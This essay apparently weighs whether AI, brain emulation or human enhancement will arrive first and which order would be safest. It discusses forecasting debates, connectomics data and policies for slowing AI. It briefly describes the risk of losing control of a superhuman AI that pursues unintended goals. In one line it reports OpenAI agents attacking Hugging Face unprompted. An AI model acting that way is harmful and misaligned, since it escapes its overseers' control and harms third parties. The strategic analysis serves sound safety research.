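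Hanson imagined a company whose tools improve one another until it can take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers would help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was decades ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

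Hanson wanted forecasts to rest on abstractions that many researchers had already tested on many cases. An abstraction, in his sense, is a description that keeps some features and ignores the rest. To work out how hard a hammer hits, one needs its length and the weight of its head but not its colour, which would matter if the hammer were a wall decoration. Hanson thought that studies of economic growth had identified the features that matter for innovation. He still complains that discussions of AI risk rely on untested abstractions. In *Vet Abstractions*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he urges people to test their abstractions on examples before trusting them.

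Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems into three kinds. Engineers can calculate the path of the first Moon rocket because they understand every part of it. If a project resembles many earlier ones, such as writing a textbook, the record of those projects predicts the outcome better than any detailed plan. But when the underlying causes change, he argued, both methods fail, and forecasters can only reason about the new causes and draw loose conclusions. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed, so it would be a poor guide to the pace of progress if minds a million times faster took over the work.

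Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's choice of cases. Hanson had grouped the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as four occasions when growth suddenly sped up, and expected a fifth. Yudkowsky replied that putting self-improving AI in the same group as farming nearly settles the question in advance. When he asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series did not continue, Hanson gave that outcome a probability between a quarter and a half, so he was relying on the series less than Yudkowsky feared.

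In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later illustrated his position with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. As the team pulled out a control rod in steps, the number of neutrons rose after each step and then levelled off. Fermi predicted that after the next step the number would keep climbing, though someone who looked only at the graph would have expected it to level off again. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. Fermi knew this would happen because he understood the cause. The number of neutrons levels off only if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one more, and the pace of AI-assisted research follows the same formula. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium, so he proposed that each side write down its theory of what improving a mind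 requires and yields, precisely enough that historical evidence could prove it wrong.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong for the period in which AI does most AI research, but much weaker for the years before that, when human researchers were doing the work, as they always had. Most of the dispute about which route comes first concerns those earlier years, so past innovation is relevant even if he is right about the later period.

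Yet Hanson's method led him to guess that emulation would come first. He projected that it would arrive in two to six decades, between 2028 and 2068, and he accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success in their field was many decades away. Yudkowsky expected AI to come first and has been right so far.

Hanson better predicted how progress would happen. He thought it less than 1% likely that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he estimated that Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. The frequent changes of leader since 2024 look much more like the progress Hanson expected, which would come from many small insights spread across competing groups. However, AI has only recently begun to speed up AI research, so what worried Yudkowsky has hardly had time to occur.

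### The experts who were 5% of the way there

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he returned to a conference in his old field, the use of probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he judged that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, without noticeably speeding up. A few others at the conference roughly agreed. He inferred that at that pace human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

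He went on asking experts he met until 2017. Most said that their subfield had come 10% of the way or less. At 5% every 20 years, the whole journey takes 400 years, so 380 remain. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies this calculation to Hanson's answers and to a larger survey of machine-learning researchers from 2016. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI.) The results differ by a factor of ten:

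| Who answered | Answers | Median time to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| At least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |

Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years' experience, which explains part of the difference. If progress has sped up, their averages include slow early years that newcomers never saw. Newcomers may also overrate the progress made since they arrived. Two-thirds of the people in the 2016 survey thought progress in their subfield was speeding up.

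The forecast has proved too pessimistic where machines can learn from digital data. In 2012 the demonstration that most impressed Hanson was of a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. Commercial AI models now describe videos routinely. In 2013 Claire Cardie, an expert on language processing, said her field had come 20% of the way in 20 years, which implies that the rest would take another 80 years. Thirteen years later, language models translate, write essays and repair software, though people still dispute whether this amounts to human-level command of language. The pessimistic estimates have been more accurate in robotics. Aaron Dollar, who studies how robots grasp objects, said his field had come less than 1% of the way in 20 years, and machines remain far behind people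 at ordinary manual work.

Extrapolating in years was a mistake because the resources behind the progress were not constant. Suppose researchers had a thousand times more computing power at the end of the 20 years than at the start. If every further 5% needed another thousandfold increase, the remaining 95% would need

$$1000^{19} = 10^{57}$$

times as much computing power. Nobody could ever supply that, and nothing suggests that a human-level mind requires it. It is more likely that people are bad at judging what fraction of such a journey lies behind them. A bank balance that grows from $1 at 10% a year reaches $100,000 after 121 years, which is a tenth of the way to a million. Somebody who extrapolated like Hanson would expect to wait nearly 1,100 more years, but the balance gets there in 24.

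This doesn't show that AI will make the remaining progress quickly, since abilities don't necessarily grow exponentially. But Hanson's survey shows that researchers can be well informed about their subject's past and still misjudge how much is left to do.

### How often do technologies jump?

If technologies nearly always improve in small steps, a route that is many years behind will rarely overtake the leader. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its authors last updated substantially in 2020, looked for exceptions. They searched for inventions that might have caused a sudden jump, found historical data on a relevant measure, and worked out how fast that measure had been improving. They expressed the size of each jump in years:

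$$\text{jump} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{old record}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the old record}$$

If a record rises by two units a year for a long period and then goes from 600 to 800 units in five years, the last 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. The jump is therefore 95 years, because five years of progress were expected anyway.

They examined 38 trends from 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. Some of these could have been flukes of sparse data. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump of at least a century that clearly departed from the earlier pattern, and just ten events caused all of these clear, large jumps. Some of the results are surprising:

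| Event | Measure | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | speed of a message | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of delivering a military load | 351 years |
| Krizhevsky's image-recognition network, 2012 | share of images labelled wrongly | less than 10 years |
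| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | playing strength | none of 10 years or more |

The network that started the boom in neural networks doesn't count as a jump on this measure, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with. More recent AI has also advanced fairly steadily. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models that don't reason step by step have gained only 6 points a year. Reasoning models therefore raised the rate of progress, and a search for sudden jumps can miss that kind of change.

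In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts concludes that large jumps are rare by default and finds the arguments that AGI will be an exception unconvincing, though it does not decisively reject them. This favours whichever route is ahead. But the analysis excludes measures that start at zero, because anything new has to go from zero to one. The number of working human emulations is such a measure. Microscopes and tracing software could improve gradually for decades before the first emulation worked, much as engines did before the first powered flight. The analysis is better evidence about how the components of emulation will improve than about when a complete emulation will arrive.

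### Which past technologies count?

Any argument from history depends on which cases are chosen. Solar power suggests that a route with useful early versions will win, but the atomic bomb shows that it might not. The experience of Engelbart's team suggests that self-improving tools achieve little, but reasoning from past cases in this way would have misled someone observing Fermi's reactor.

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its 32% is more like an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a broader sample and found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that only a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 of 50, or 8%.

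Whether a technology appears to have jumped ahead also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per kilogram but not clearly in energy per dollar. Among the trends that AI Impacts examined, 13 of the 16 that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, contained a jump. Only two of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job contained one, and neither was large. The curve used to project past progress can also change the size of a jump. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expected ships to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one expected their growth to keep accelerating, which also fits the data.

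A more informative test of the payoff argument would start with a list of goals that people have pursued by two or more routes. Researchers would fix the rule for choosing the goals before looking at which route won, and would include routes that everyone abandoned. For each route they would record its funding, what its early versions earned and when it succeeded. Early sales might still accompany early success without causing it, because a technology that is easy to develop might also have useful early versions for that reason. Comparing routes that experts had considered equally difficult at the start would help, if the experts recorded their opinions at the time.

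Older inventions cannot settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because humans made all of them. The most useful evidence would come from AI research. Yudkowsky's theory predicts that progress will accelerate sharply if AI takes over more of that research while the supply of chips grows at its usual rate. The acceleration should be modest if progress still depends mainly on thousands of small insights, experiments and other inputs, as it did for Engelbart. METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace is an early measurement of this kind, but it comes from only one company and is compatible with either theory.

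## Does progress on one route bring the others closer?

AI, brain emulation and human enhancement depend on some of the same technologies, so progress on one route can bring another closer. The same chips can run a language model or a brain simulation. AI software traces neurons through microscope images, and discoveries about the brain have given AI researchers a few useful ideas. But progress on one route makes another arrive sooner only if it speeds up the prerequisite that would otherwise arrive last.

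The largest spillover might come from finished AI. Suppose that emulation would arrive at time $T_E$ without help from AGI, that AGI arrives at $T_A$, and that AGI could complete the work on emulation $d$ years later. Emulation then arrives at

$$\min(T_E,\; T_A + d)$$

If emulation would take until 2048 without AGI, but AGI arrives in 2035 and takes two years to develop emulation, it arrives in 2037. A forecast for emulation is therefore partly a forecast for AI. AGI's help could bring emulation forward by many years, but not ahead of AGI itself, because $d$, the time AGI takes to develop emulation, can't be negative.

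### From brain science to AI

Bostrom argued in 2014 that attempts to emulate a brain would probably produce brain-inspired AI first. He expected researchers to make a crude emulation, with a distorted, roughly human mind, before they could make a perfect one that kept a person's beliefs, desires and personality. Even before the crude emulation, they would probably know enough about how brains compute for somebody to build an AI on the same principles. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book, describes the two technologies as coupled, so people who try to build an emulation may get brain-inspired AI instead.

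The argument works because partial knowledge of the brain is more useful for building AI than for emulation. An AI might need only a few of the brain's principles, whereas an emulation needs nearly all the details. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of emulation's problems would advance AI without delivering an emulation, though these percentages are rhetorical.

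A commenter on the post mostly agreed, but made an exception for whole-brain wiring maps. That seems right, because a wiring map is mostly detail, while a learning rule is more like a principle that a programmer could try out the same week. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a project that combined a map of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to produce what the paper calls the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. Bostrom's argument depends on intermediate results like this one, though nobody knows whether it will help AI.

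The record so far gives his argument little support. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, lists 20 major innovations in deep learning and classifies them by how much each drew on neuroscience. Only two, the idea of a neural network and convolutional networks, have a strong link. Five have a weak link and 13 have none. The newest innovation with any link dates from 2014. Someone else might classify a few differently, but that probably wouldn't change the pattern.

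The memo also estimates how much AI would gain from $100 million spent on emulation. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of the world's yearly spending on research into how brains compute. The money would then bring AI forward by

$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \text{ days} \approx 0.8 \text{ days}.$$

Under the memo's lower and higher assumptions, the answer ranges from 0.2 to 4 days. These figures are rough, and Anthropic's Claude helped produce them.

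An average this small could come from a rare but large effect. The memo gives the example of a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea and brings AI forward by five years. At the same level of spending, $100 million is about 0.7% of a decade's relevant research. If every dollar were equally likely to pay for the discovery, the investment would have about a one-in-700 chance of doing so. The actual gain would be either five years or nothing, and the expected gain would be 2.6 days.

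The estimate is a good reason to think that one grant would hardly affect when AI arrives. But Bostrom was describing a programme that gets close to a working emulation, so the estimate doesn't refute him. Such a programme might cost up to a thousand times as much, and its researchers would have to work out the brain's learning rules, the part most likely to interest AI researchers. At the memo's rate, $100 billion would bring AI forward by about two years, although much of the money would go to microscopes rather than to developing ideas.

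A stronger reason to doubt Bostrom's prediction is that AI has advanced this far without help from emulation. If present methods reach AGI, brain-inspired AI will come too late to affect the order in which the technologies arrive, but an idea from neuroscience could matter a great deal if those methods stall.

### Would better probes favour emulation?

Some tools, such as nanoscale neural probes, might help emulation much more than they help brain-inspired AI, as Eth (2017) argued in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. These probes are hypothetical devices small enough to work inside a living brain and record its activity at a finer scale than a single cell.

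Eth argues that much of the brain's computation happens at this scale. Dendrites and axons process signals as well as carry them. Neurons use about 10 common transmitters and 200 less common chemicals, and they can also influence each other through electric fields. Existing instruments can't record all this across the circuits of a living brain, so he concludes that emulation is unlikely without the probes. Brain-inspired AI could more easily do without them, because it doesn't have to match a particular brain. Where a brain process is still unexplained, programmers can substitute an algorithm that does the same job.

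Eth acknowledges that the probes would also help brain-inspired AI catch up with AI designed without reference to the brain. He thinks this effect matters less, because emulation and brain-inspired AI depend on much the same science and so might arrive close together, while other AI could arrive much earlier or much later than either. Speeding up one technology by a year is more likely to change which arrives first when the two would otherwise arrive close together.

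Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that emulation and brain-inspired AI are equally likely to come first, as are brain-inspired AI and other AI. The gap in arrival times has a standard deviation of three years for the first pair and 20 years for the second. If the probes shift each gap by one year, emulation overtakes brain-inspired AI in about 13% of cases, while brain-inspired AI overtakes other AI in only 2%.

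Bostrom would reject the assumption that emulation is equally likely to come first. If brain-inspired AI were ahead by ten years on average, with the same three-year spread, a one-year shift would change which came first in about one case in a thousand. Eth's argument therefore works only if the probes speed up emulation by many years or the two technologies are already close. The argument also matters less now, because AI that isn't modelled on the brain is so far ahead that it may arrive before either of them.

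No one has shown that the probes are a prerequisite, either. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap proposed combining scans of dead tissue with experiments on living cells. Eth doubts that this would capture enough, since neurons may behave differently in a dish. Evidence that synapse size predicts synapse strength supports the roadmap, but strength is only one of the many properties an emulation needs.

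### What AI has done for brain mapping

AI's effect on brain science is easier to measure, and part of it comes through shared hardware and software. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, modellers have moved from specialised supercomputers to graphics chips, and one chip can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system. They also fit brain models to data with automatic differentiation, a general form of backpropagation. But AI companies buy these chips for circuits that multiply large tables of numbers, and brain simulations can't use those circuits. By the memo's figures, simulations can therefore reach only about a fifteenth of an H100 chip's peak speed.

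The best evidence concerns proofreading. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on decisions that people had made while mapping the male fly's nervous system. Software proposes pairs of fragments that may belong to the same neuron, and a person decides whether to join each pair. Only about 20% of the proposals are correct.

They trained the network on 40,000 of these decisions and tested it on 20,000 others. It found 90% of the correct joins, and at least 90% of the joins it recommended were correct. Of every 10,000 proposed joins, 2,000 are correct, and people could find 1,800 of those by checking only the 2,000 or so that the network recommends.

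Huang and colleagues also ran the network on about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined. It attached 200,000 of them automatically, with an expected error rate below 3%, which raised the share of synapses with both partners identified by 1.3 percentage points. A person does about 200 such tasks a day, so attaching that many by hand would take one person about four years. The network improved accuracy but didn't save four years of work, because people would otherwise have left those fragments alone.

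Google has tried to improve the tracing itself. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a model that learned from 1,795 mouse axons to generate realistic artificial ones. Adding these shapes to the training data of Google's tracing system reduced its errors by 4.4%. The researchers calculate that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain.

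Their calculation also gives a rough estimate of the remaining work. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, and 4.4% of the proofreading takes 157 person-years, all of it would take about 3,600. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about six minutes for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons, far below Schons's figure of 40 hours or more. The two figures may assume different standards of accuracy, and nobody has yet tested the lower one on a whole mouse brain.

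Human brains show how much further automation has to go. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. For a whole brain, as the memo calculates, that would come to

$$86 \text{ billion} \times 3.5 \text{ hours} \approx 300 \text{ billion person-hours},$$

or 150 million people working for a year. A saving of 80% would leave 60 billion hours. Even at six minutes a neuron, the work would take more than four million person-years. A staff of 4,000 could finish in a year only if each neuron took a third of a second, so the software would have to correct nearly all of its own mistakes.

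General-purpose models might eventually help to close this gap. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tests whether language models can proofread, as a step towards AI agents that do the whole job. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) compares vision-language models with specialist networks, using corrections experts made to data from four species. For some kinds of mistake, its full test set has few examples from people. It includes 22,094 mouse cases concerning two neurons wrongly merged into one, but only 60 human cases.

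Some future savings will come from chemistry instead. E11 Bio (2024), which develops brain-mapping methods, is working on what it calls a self-proofreading platform. The general idea is to give each neuron its own molecular barcode, so that software can match separated fragments without following a thin fibre between them.

Accurate brain maps still need human proofreaders. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) presents software that corrects some wrongly merged neurons by following rules about their shapes, but accurate large maps require further proofreading. Huang and colleagues expect manual work to remain necessary in the near term, and Januszewski and Jain say that checking a fly's brain still takes years of human effort.

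AI has done less for functional models, which will probably be ready last. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which simulates the fly's nervous system, used Claude models to write parts of the code. That may have saved programming time, but a coding assistant can't supply the missing measurements of living neurons.

### How soon could emulation follow AGI?

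The memo asks how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. It assumes that AI would do the tracing, programming and experimental design at almost no cost. The remaining steps are physical, and most have to happen in order:

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules that neurons and synapses follow | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature, and at least two batches are necessary |
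| Validate the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Prepare and scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical treatment alone takes several weeks |

The shortest times add up to seven months, so the memo's minimum of about six months requires some overlap. It also requires simulations to replace most of the experiments, everything to work the first time, and about $10 billion of equipment. The memo gives more than 12 months as a more realistic estimate.

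The first step has the widest cost range because nobody knows how many experiments it needs. In each one, researchers would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it, wait, and then destroy it to see how its molecules had changed. A million of these experiments would cost about $100 million, and 100 million experiments would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

The three-month estimate for scanning a human brain looks optimistic. By the memo's figures, a one-year scan would take about 16,000 microscopes, so a three-month scan would take about 64,000. Factories currently make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. The memo calls the manufacturing a modest industrial task that could proceed during the earlier steps, but the main difficulty it identifies is the supply of components, which AI could not produce quickly. The figure of 16,000 also assumes that engineers can combine the resolution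 of LICONN, the expansion method, with much faster optics. With the equipment that LICONN's developers used, a one-year scan would take about 900,000 microscopes.

The scan might also have to record more chemistry. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a proposal for faster uploading, includes the argument that an emulation needs the densities of at least dozens of kinds of protein in each neuron's membrane. Schons suggests that it might take hundreds of molecular labels. Expansion microscopy can show four to six labels in one pass, so 100 would take about 20 passes, with 20 times the imaging time or 20 times the microscopes. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that if a few hundred types of cell each behave consistently, a scan would only have to identify each cell's type.

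Schons is more pessimistic about AI's help in general. He doubts that its gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve slow work with living tissue and some of which require skills that take years to learn. If emulation would take 22 years without AI, and half of that is laboratory work that AI can't speed up, it would still take at least 11 years with AI. The memo's estimate is much shorter because it assumes that AI would choose the right experiments almost immediately and that money would let laboratories run them in parallel. Schons was forecasting progress under more ordinary conditions, so both could be right.

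The delay could also be shorter than the memo suggests. AI can't make neurons mature faster, but it might replace more of the experiments with molecular simulations. A simulated measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, so the algorithms would have to improve enormously. Eth expects better AI to help nanotechnology, which could also shorten the delay by providing probes that read a living brain without slicing it.

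The memo estimates that a human connectome would take up two petabytes. Sending that much data over a year would require about 63 megabytes a second, which a fast home internet connection could carry, although according to the memo, probably no signal could carry petabytes out of a living brain without damaging it. It would be harder to get probes close enough to read 170 trillion synapses, and no such probe exists.

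The memo's question is about AGI, but its calculation describes what superintelligent AI could do. An AGI that only matched human professionals would still run many failed experiments, so emulation would arrive more than a year after AGI unless superintelligence followed AGI very quickly. If it did, superhuman intelligence would exist before emulation was finished, so emulation could not be the first route to it.

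AI could even delay emulation by removing the commercial reason for it. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, by the memo's estimate. Anyone who only wanted intellectual work would choose the AI, so the $10 billion would have to come from people who wanted an emulation for another reason, such as science or the hope of surviving as one.

### Enhancement

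AI might help human enhancement by making genetic scores more accurate or predicting which edits are safe. It can't shorten childhood, however, so its help could show results much sooner in treatments for adults than in embryo methods. Work on brain emulation might help too, since Eth thinks nanoscale probes could lead to better brain-computer interfaces.

Making people more intelligent would probably speed up every route, including AI, as Bostrom expects. But the effect would come late, because embryo selection can add few researchers before the 2040s, even if it works as well as its sellers claim.

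Only AI's contribution to brain mapping and simulation has been measured, and the best measurements come from flies and small samples of mouse brain. The estimated delay from AGI to emulation is a reasoned guess, since nobody has completed any of the three steps for a mammal. The effects of enhancement are conjecture. So is the prediction that emulation research will lead to brain-inspired AI, though neuroscience did help AI in its early decades. These spillovers are unlikely to help emulation or enhancement overtake AI, because the best-supported one comes from AI itself and would be greatest after AGI had arrived.

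## Which order would be safest, and could it be brought about?

AI will probably come first unless somebody intervenes. Anyone who prefers a different order would have to delay AI, speed up another route by decades, or both. The effort would be worthwhile only if the other order were much safer.

Most people who care about the order worry about losing control of AI. An AI far more capable than any person might pursue goals nobody intended, and people might be unable to stop it. Bostrom calls the task of preventing this the control problem.

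### Emulation first

Supporters of this order hope an emulation would be safer than an AI because it would think like the person it copies. *Superintelligence 27* lists three possible benefits that Bostrom considered: people have more experience of how human minds perform, emulations would inherit human values, and the world might change more slowly.

He had doubts about all of them. Nobody knows how an emulation would behave after someone modified it, whereas programmers could design an AI to be easy to understand. That reply was stronger in 2014 than it is now, because developers don't understand today's trained systems well. Even a perfect emulation would be only as kind as the person it copied. Copying a person's values might also take more accuracy than copying their skill at accounting, so a crude emulation could sell well without having a conscience.

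The change might be slower if emulations needed so much hardware that few could run, or if they were faster and more numerous than people but not better thinkers. But if the functional model is finished last, there will already be a large hardware overhang, and the change could be very abrupt.

Emulated researchers might also work on the control problem. Two thousand of them at human speed would do 2,000 years of research every year, and faster ones could monitor an AI that worked too quickly for ordinary people to follow. The neuroscientist Randal Koene gave a different reason for emulation in a 2012 book chapter. He expected machines to compete with humans, and wanted human minds to be able to adapt too, by moving to better hardware.

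Emulations would be easy to mistreat, however. An owner could copy a hard-working person a thousand times, delete the copies that complained, and restore the others every morning from a version saved when the person was rested. Shulman suggested similar methods for keeping emulated workers loyal. If emulations are conscious, this could be cruelty on an enormous scale, and outsiders would find it hard to detect.

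Owners would also be tempted to alter emulations. Since nobody understands how a brain produces intelligence, an obvious method would be to make random changes to many copies and keep the cleverest. Most changes would do damage, and a cleverer copy might no longer share the original's values. The first volunteers might not be cautious people, because early scans would destroy their brains. Strict regulation could prevent much of this, but it would have to be in place before the first emulation.

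### One dangerous transition or two

Someone would probably still build superhuman AI after emulations arrived. The world would then have to survive both transitions. If $a$ is the risk of catastrophe from emulation and $b$ the risk from AI afterwards, the total risk is

$$R = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI carries a 30% risk if it comes first. If emulation comes first, carries a 10% risk and reduces the later risk from AI to 20%, the total is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8$, or 28%, slightly better than AI first. If the later risk falls only to 25%, the total is 32.5%, which is worse. The two orders are equally safe when the later risk is about 22%, so emulation would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk from AI just to make up for its own.

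Bostrom had several reasons to expect the later risk to fall. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so the arrival of AI would be less of a shock. An AI would also have a smaller advantage over the emulations that had to control it than over ordinary people. And the group that led in emulation might keep its lead long enough to develop AI without close rivals.

*Superintelligence 27* lists the conditions under which Bostrom thought promoting emulation would look better. One is pessimism about whether ordinary people can solve the control problem, since emulated researchers would then be more valuable. Another is less concern about a second transition, or about a world in which many powers compete and none is in charge. A third is that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, because a modest push could then change which came first. This last condition looks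 much harder to meet in 2026 than it did in 2014.

The remaining important condition is that emulation research must be unlikely to produce brain-inspired AI instead. Suppose such AI carried a 40% risk. In the favourable example above, a one-in-six chance of getting it instead of emulation would raise the total risk from 28% to 30% and cancel the whole advantage. A donor could try to avoid this by funding brain scanners rather than research on how neurons work, but the functional model would then be more likely to come last, with a large overhang.

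### Enhancement first

Enhancement might avoid the problem of two dangerous transitions. People selected as embryos would grow up among other people and start work a few at a time, so their arrival would probably be much less dangerous than that of emulations. This was part of the appeal of Bostrom's "competent humans first". Benson-Tilsen also favours enhancement, hoping that much more intelligent people would deal better with the danger from AI.

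Yudkowsky has changed his view of how to get there. In his 2008 chapter, he wrote that he would welcome enhanced people building a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one, but he expected building AI to be easier than enhancing people and thought waiting for them could be fatal. In *Time* in 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a halt again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky has suggested using such a halt to make people more intelligent.

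Enhanced people could also speed up AI, as Bostrom expected. Suppose that today's researchers need 20 years to build superhuman AI and 30 years to solve the control problem. If enhanced researchers did both kinds of work twice as fast, they would need 10 and 15 years. AI would still arrive before anyone could control it, but the gap would be five years instead of ten. Control would come first only if enhancement sped up control research more than 1.5 times as much as AI research. This is possible, because AI research depends heavily on chips and experiments, while control research may depend more on insight. But AI companies could hire most of the enhanced researchers to make AI more capable.

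Greater intelligence may not solve the political problem either. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They explained that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories are already unusually clever and understand the problem, but they lack a way to make everyone slow down together.

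### AI first

If superhuman AI arrived first and people could control it, it could help them manage the later arrival of emulation and enhancement. The world would then have to survive only one transition without superhuman help. AI could also speed up progress on the other routes and in medicine generally.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he moved from biology to AI in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research. He argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build it. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

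Yet he wants AI to advance more slowly. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

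With the invented figures, a slowdown that cut the AI-first risk from 30% to 25% would make that order safer than emulation first, at 28%. Supporters of emulation first therefore have to compare their plan with careful AI development as well as with an uncontrolled race.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei says people can build AI safely but doesn't explain why he believes it. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound every relevant party. If Amodei said yes, he would disagree with supporters of enhancement mainly about what is politically possible, but if he said no, he would have to defend building AI first even if everyone could agree to wait.

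Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is less confident than Amodei about safety. The institute wrote in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be good enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

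### Speeding up and slowing down

Differential technological development, a policy that Bostrom named in 2002, aims to change the order by speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Its supporters assume that people will eventually invent most useful technologies if research continues, so permanent prevention is unlikely, but a different order may be possible. For example, a vaccine is much more useful if it arrives before a new virus than after it.

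Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter explains why speeding up a technology is usually easier than slowing or stopping it. He classified strategies by how many people must cooperate. Speeding up a technology, he thought, takes only a small group with enough talent and money. In his classification, slowing one down takes a majority, for example of a country's voters or of the world's governments, and stopping one completely takes everyone, because a single defector can ruin the effort.

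A few rich donors could double emulation's small budget, but no small group could halve AI's. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought strategies that needed everyone's cooperation were unworkable, and the worldwide halt to AI development he now demands looks like one of them. But he thinks the alternative is almost certain extinction, and if he is right, even a small chance of success would be worth pursuing. A halt also might not need everyone, since few companies make the most advanced AI chips and few can afford tens of thousands of them.

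Critics of differential technological development doubt that people can tell in advance which technologies are protective. For example, researchers developed the method of training language models on human ratings of their answers partly to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful, which helped attract the money that sped up AI development.

The reasoning also tends to be long, and *Superintelligence 27* warns that arguments with many detailed steps can be brittle, since every step has to be right. The same post criticises Bostrom's suggestion that computer hardware may already be good enough for most of the ways it helps people communicate and deliberate. People in the 1800s could have made the same judgement about machines and would have been wrong.

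A slowdown can also benefit the wrong people. Companies that slow down alone may lose influence to less careful competitors. If the law slows everyone down, large companies may find it easier to comply than small ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made this objection to Amodei's plan, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks has a point, since the fixed costs of compliance are harder for small companies to afford, but a law could apply only to developers who spend billions of dollars on training.

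These criticisms apply most to ambitious plans to change the order in which several technologies arrive over decades. Measures such as paying more people to study the control problem are less vulnerable to them, because that work would be useful in almost any order.

### How long would AI have to wait?

For another route to come first, AI would need a delay of at least

$$T_{\text{other route}} - T_{\text{AI}}$$

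years, where each $T$ is a date of arrival without a slowdown. Nobody knows when superhuman AI would arrive, so the table uses three dates. It takes 2048 for emulation, from Schons's schedule. For enhancement, it takes 2052 as the year when children from embryos selected now would finish their doctorates, and 2062 as the year when researchers produced by repeated selection would start work.

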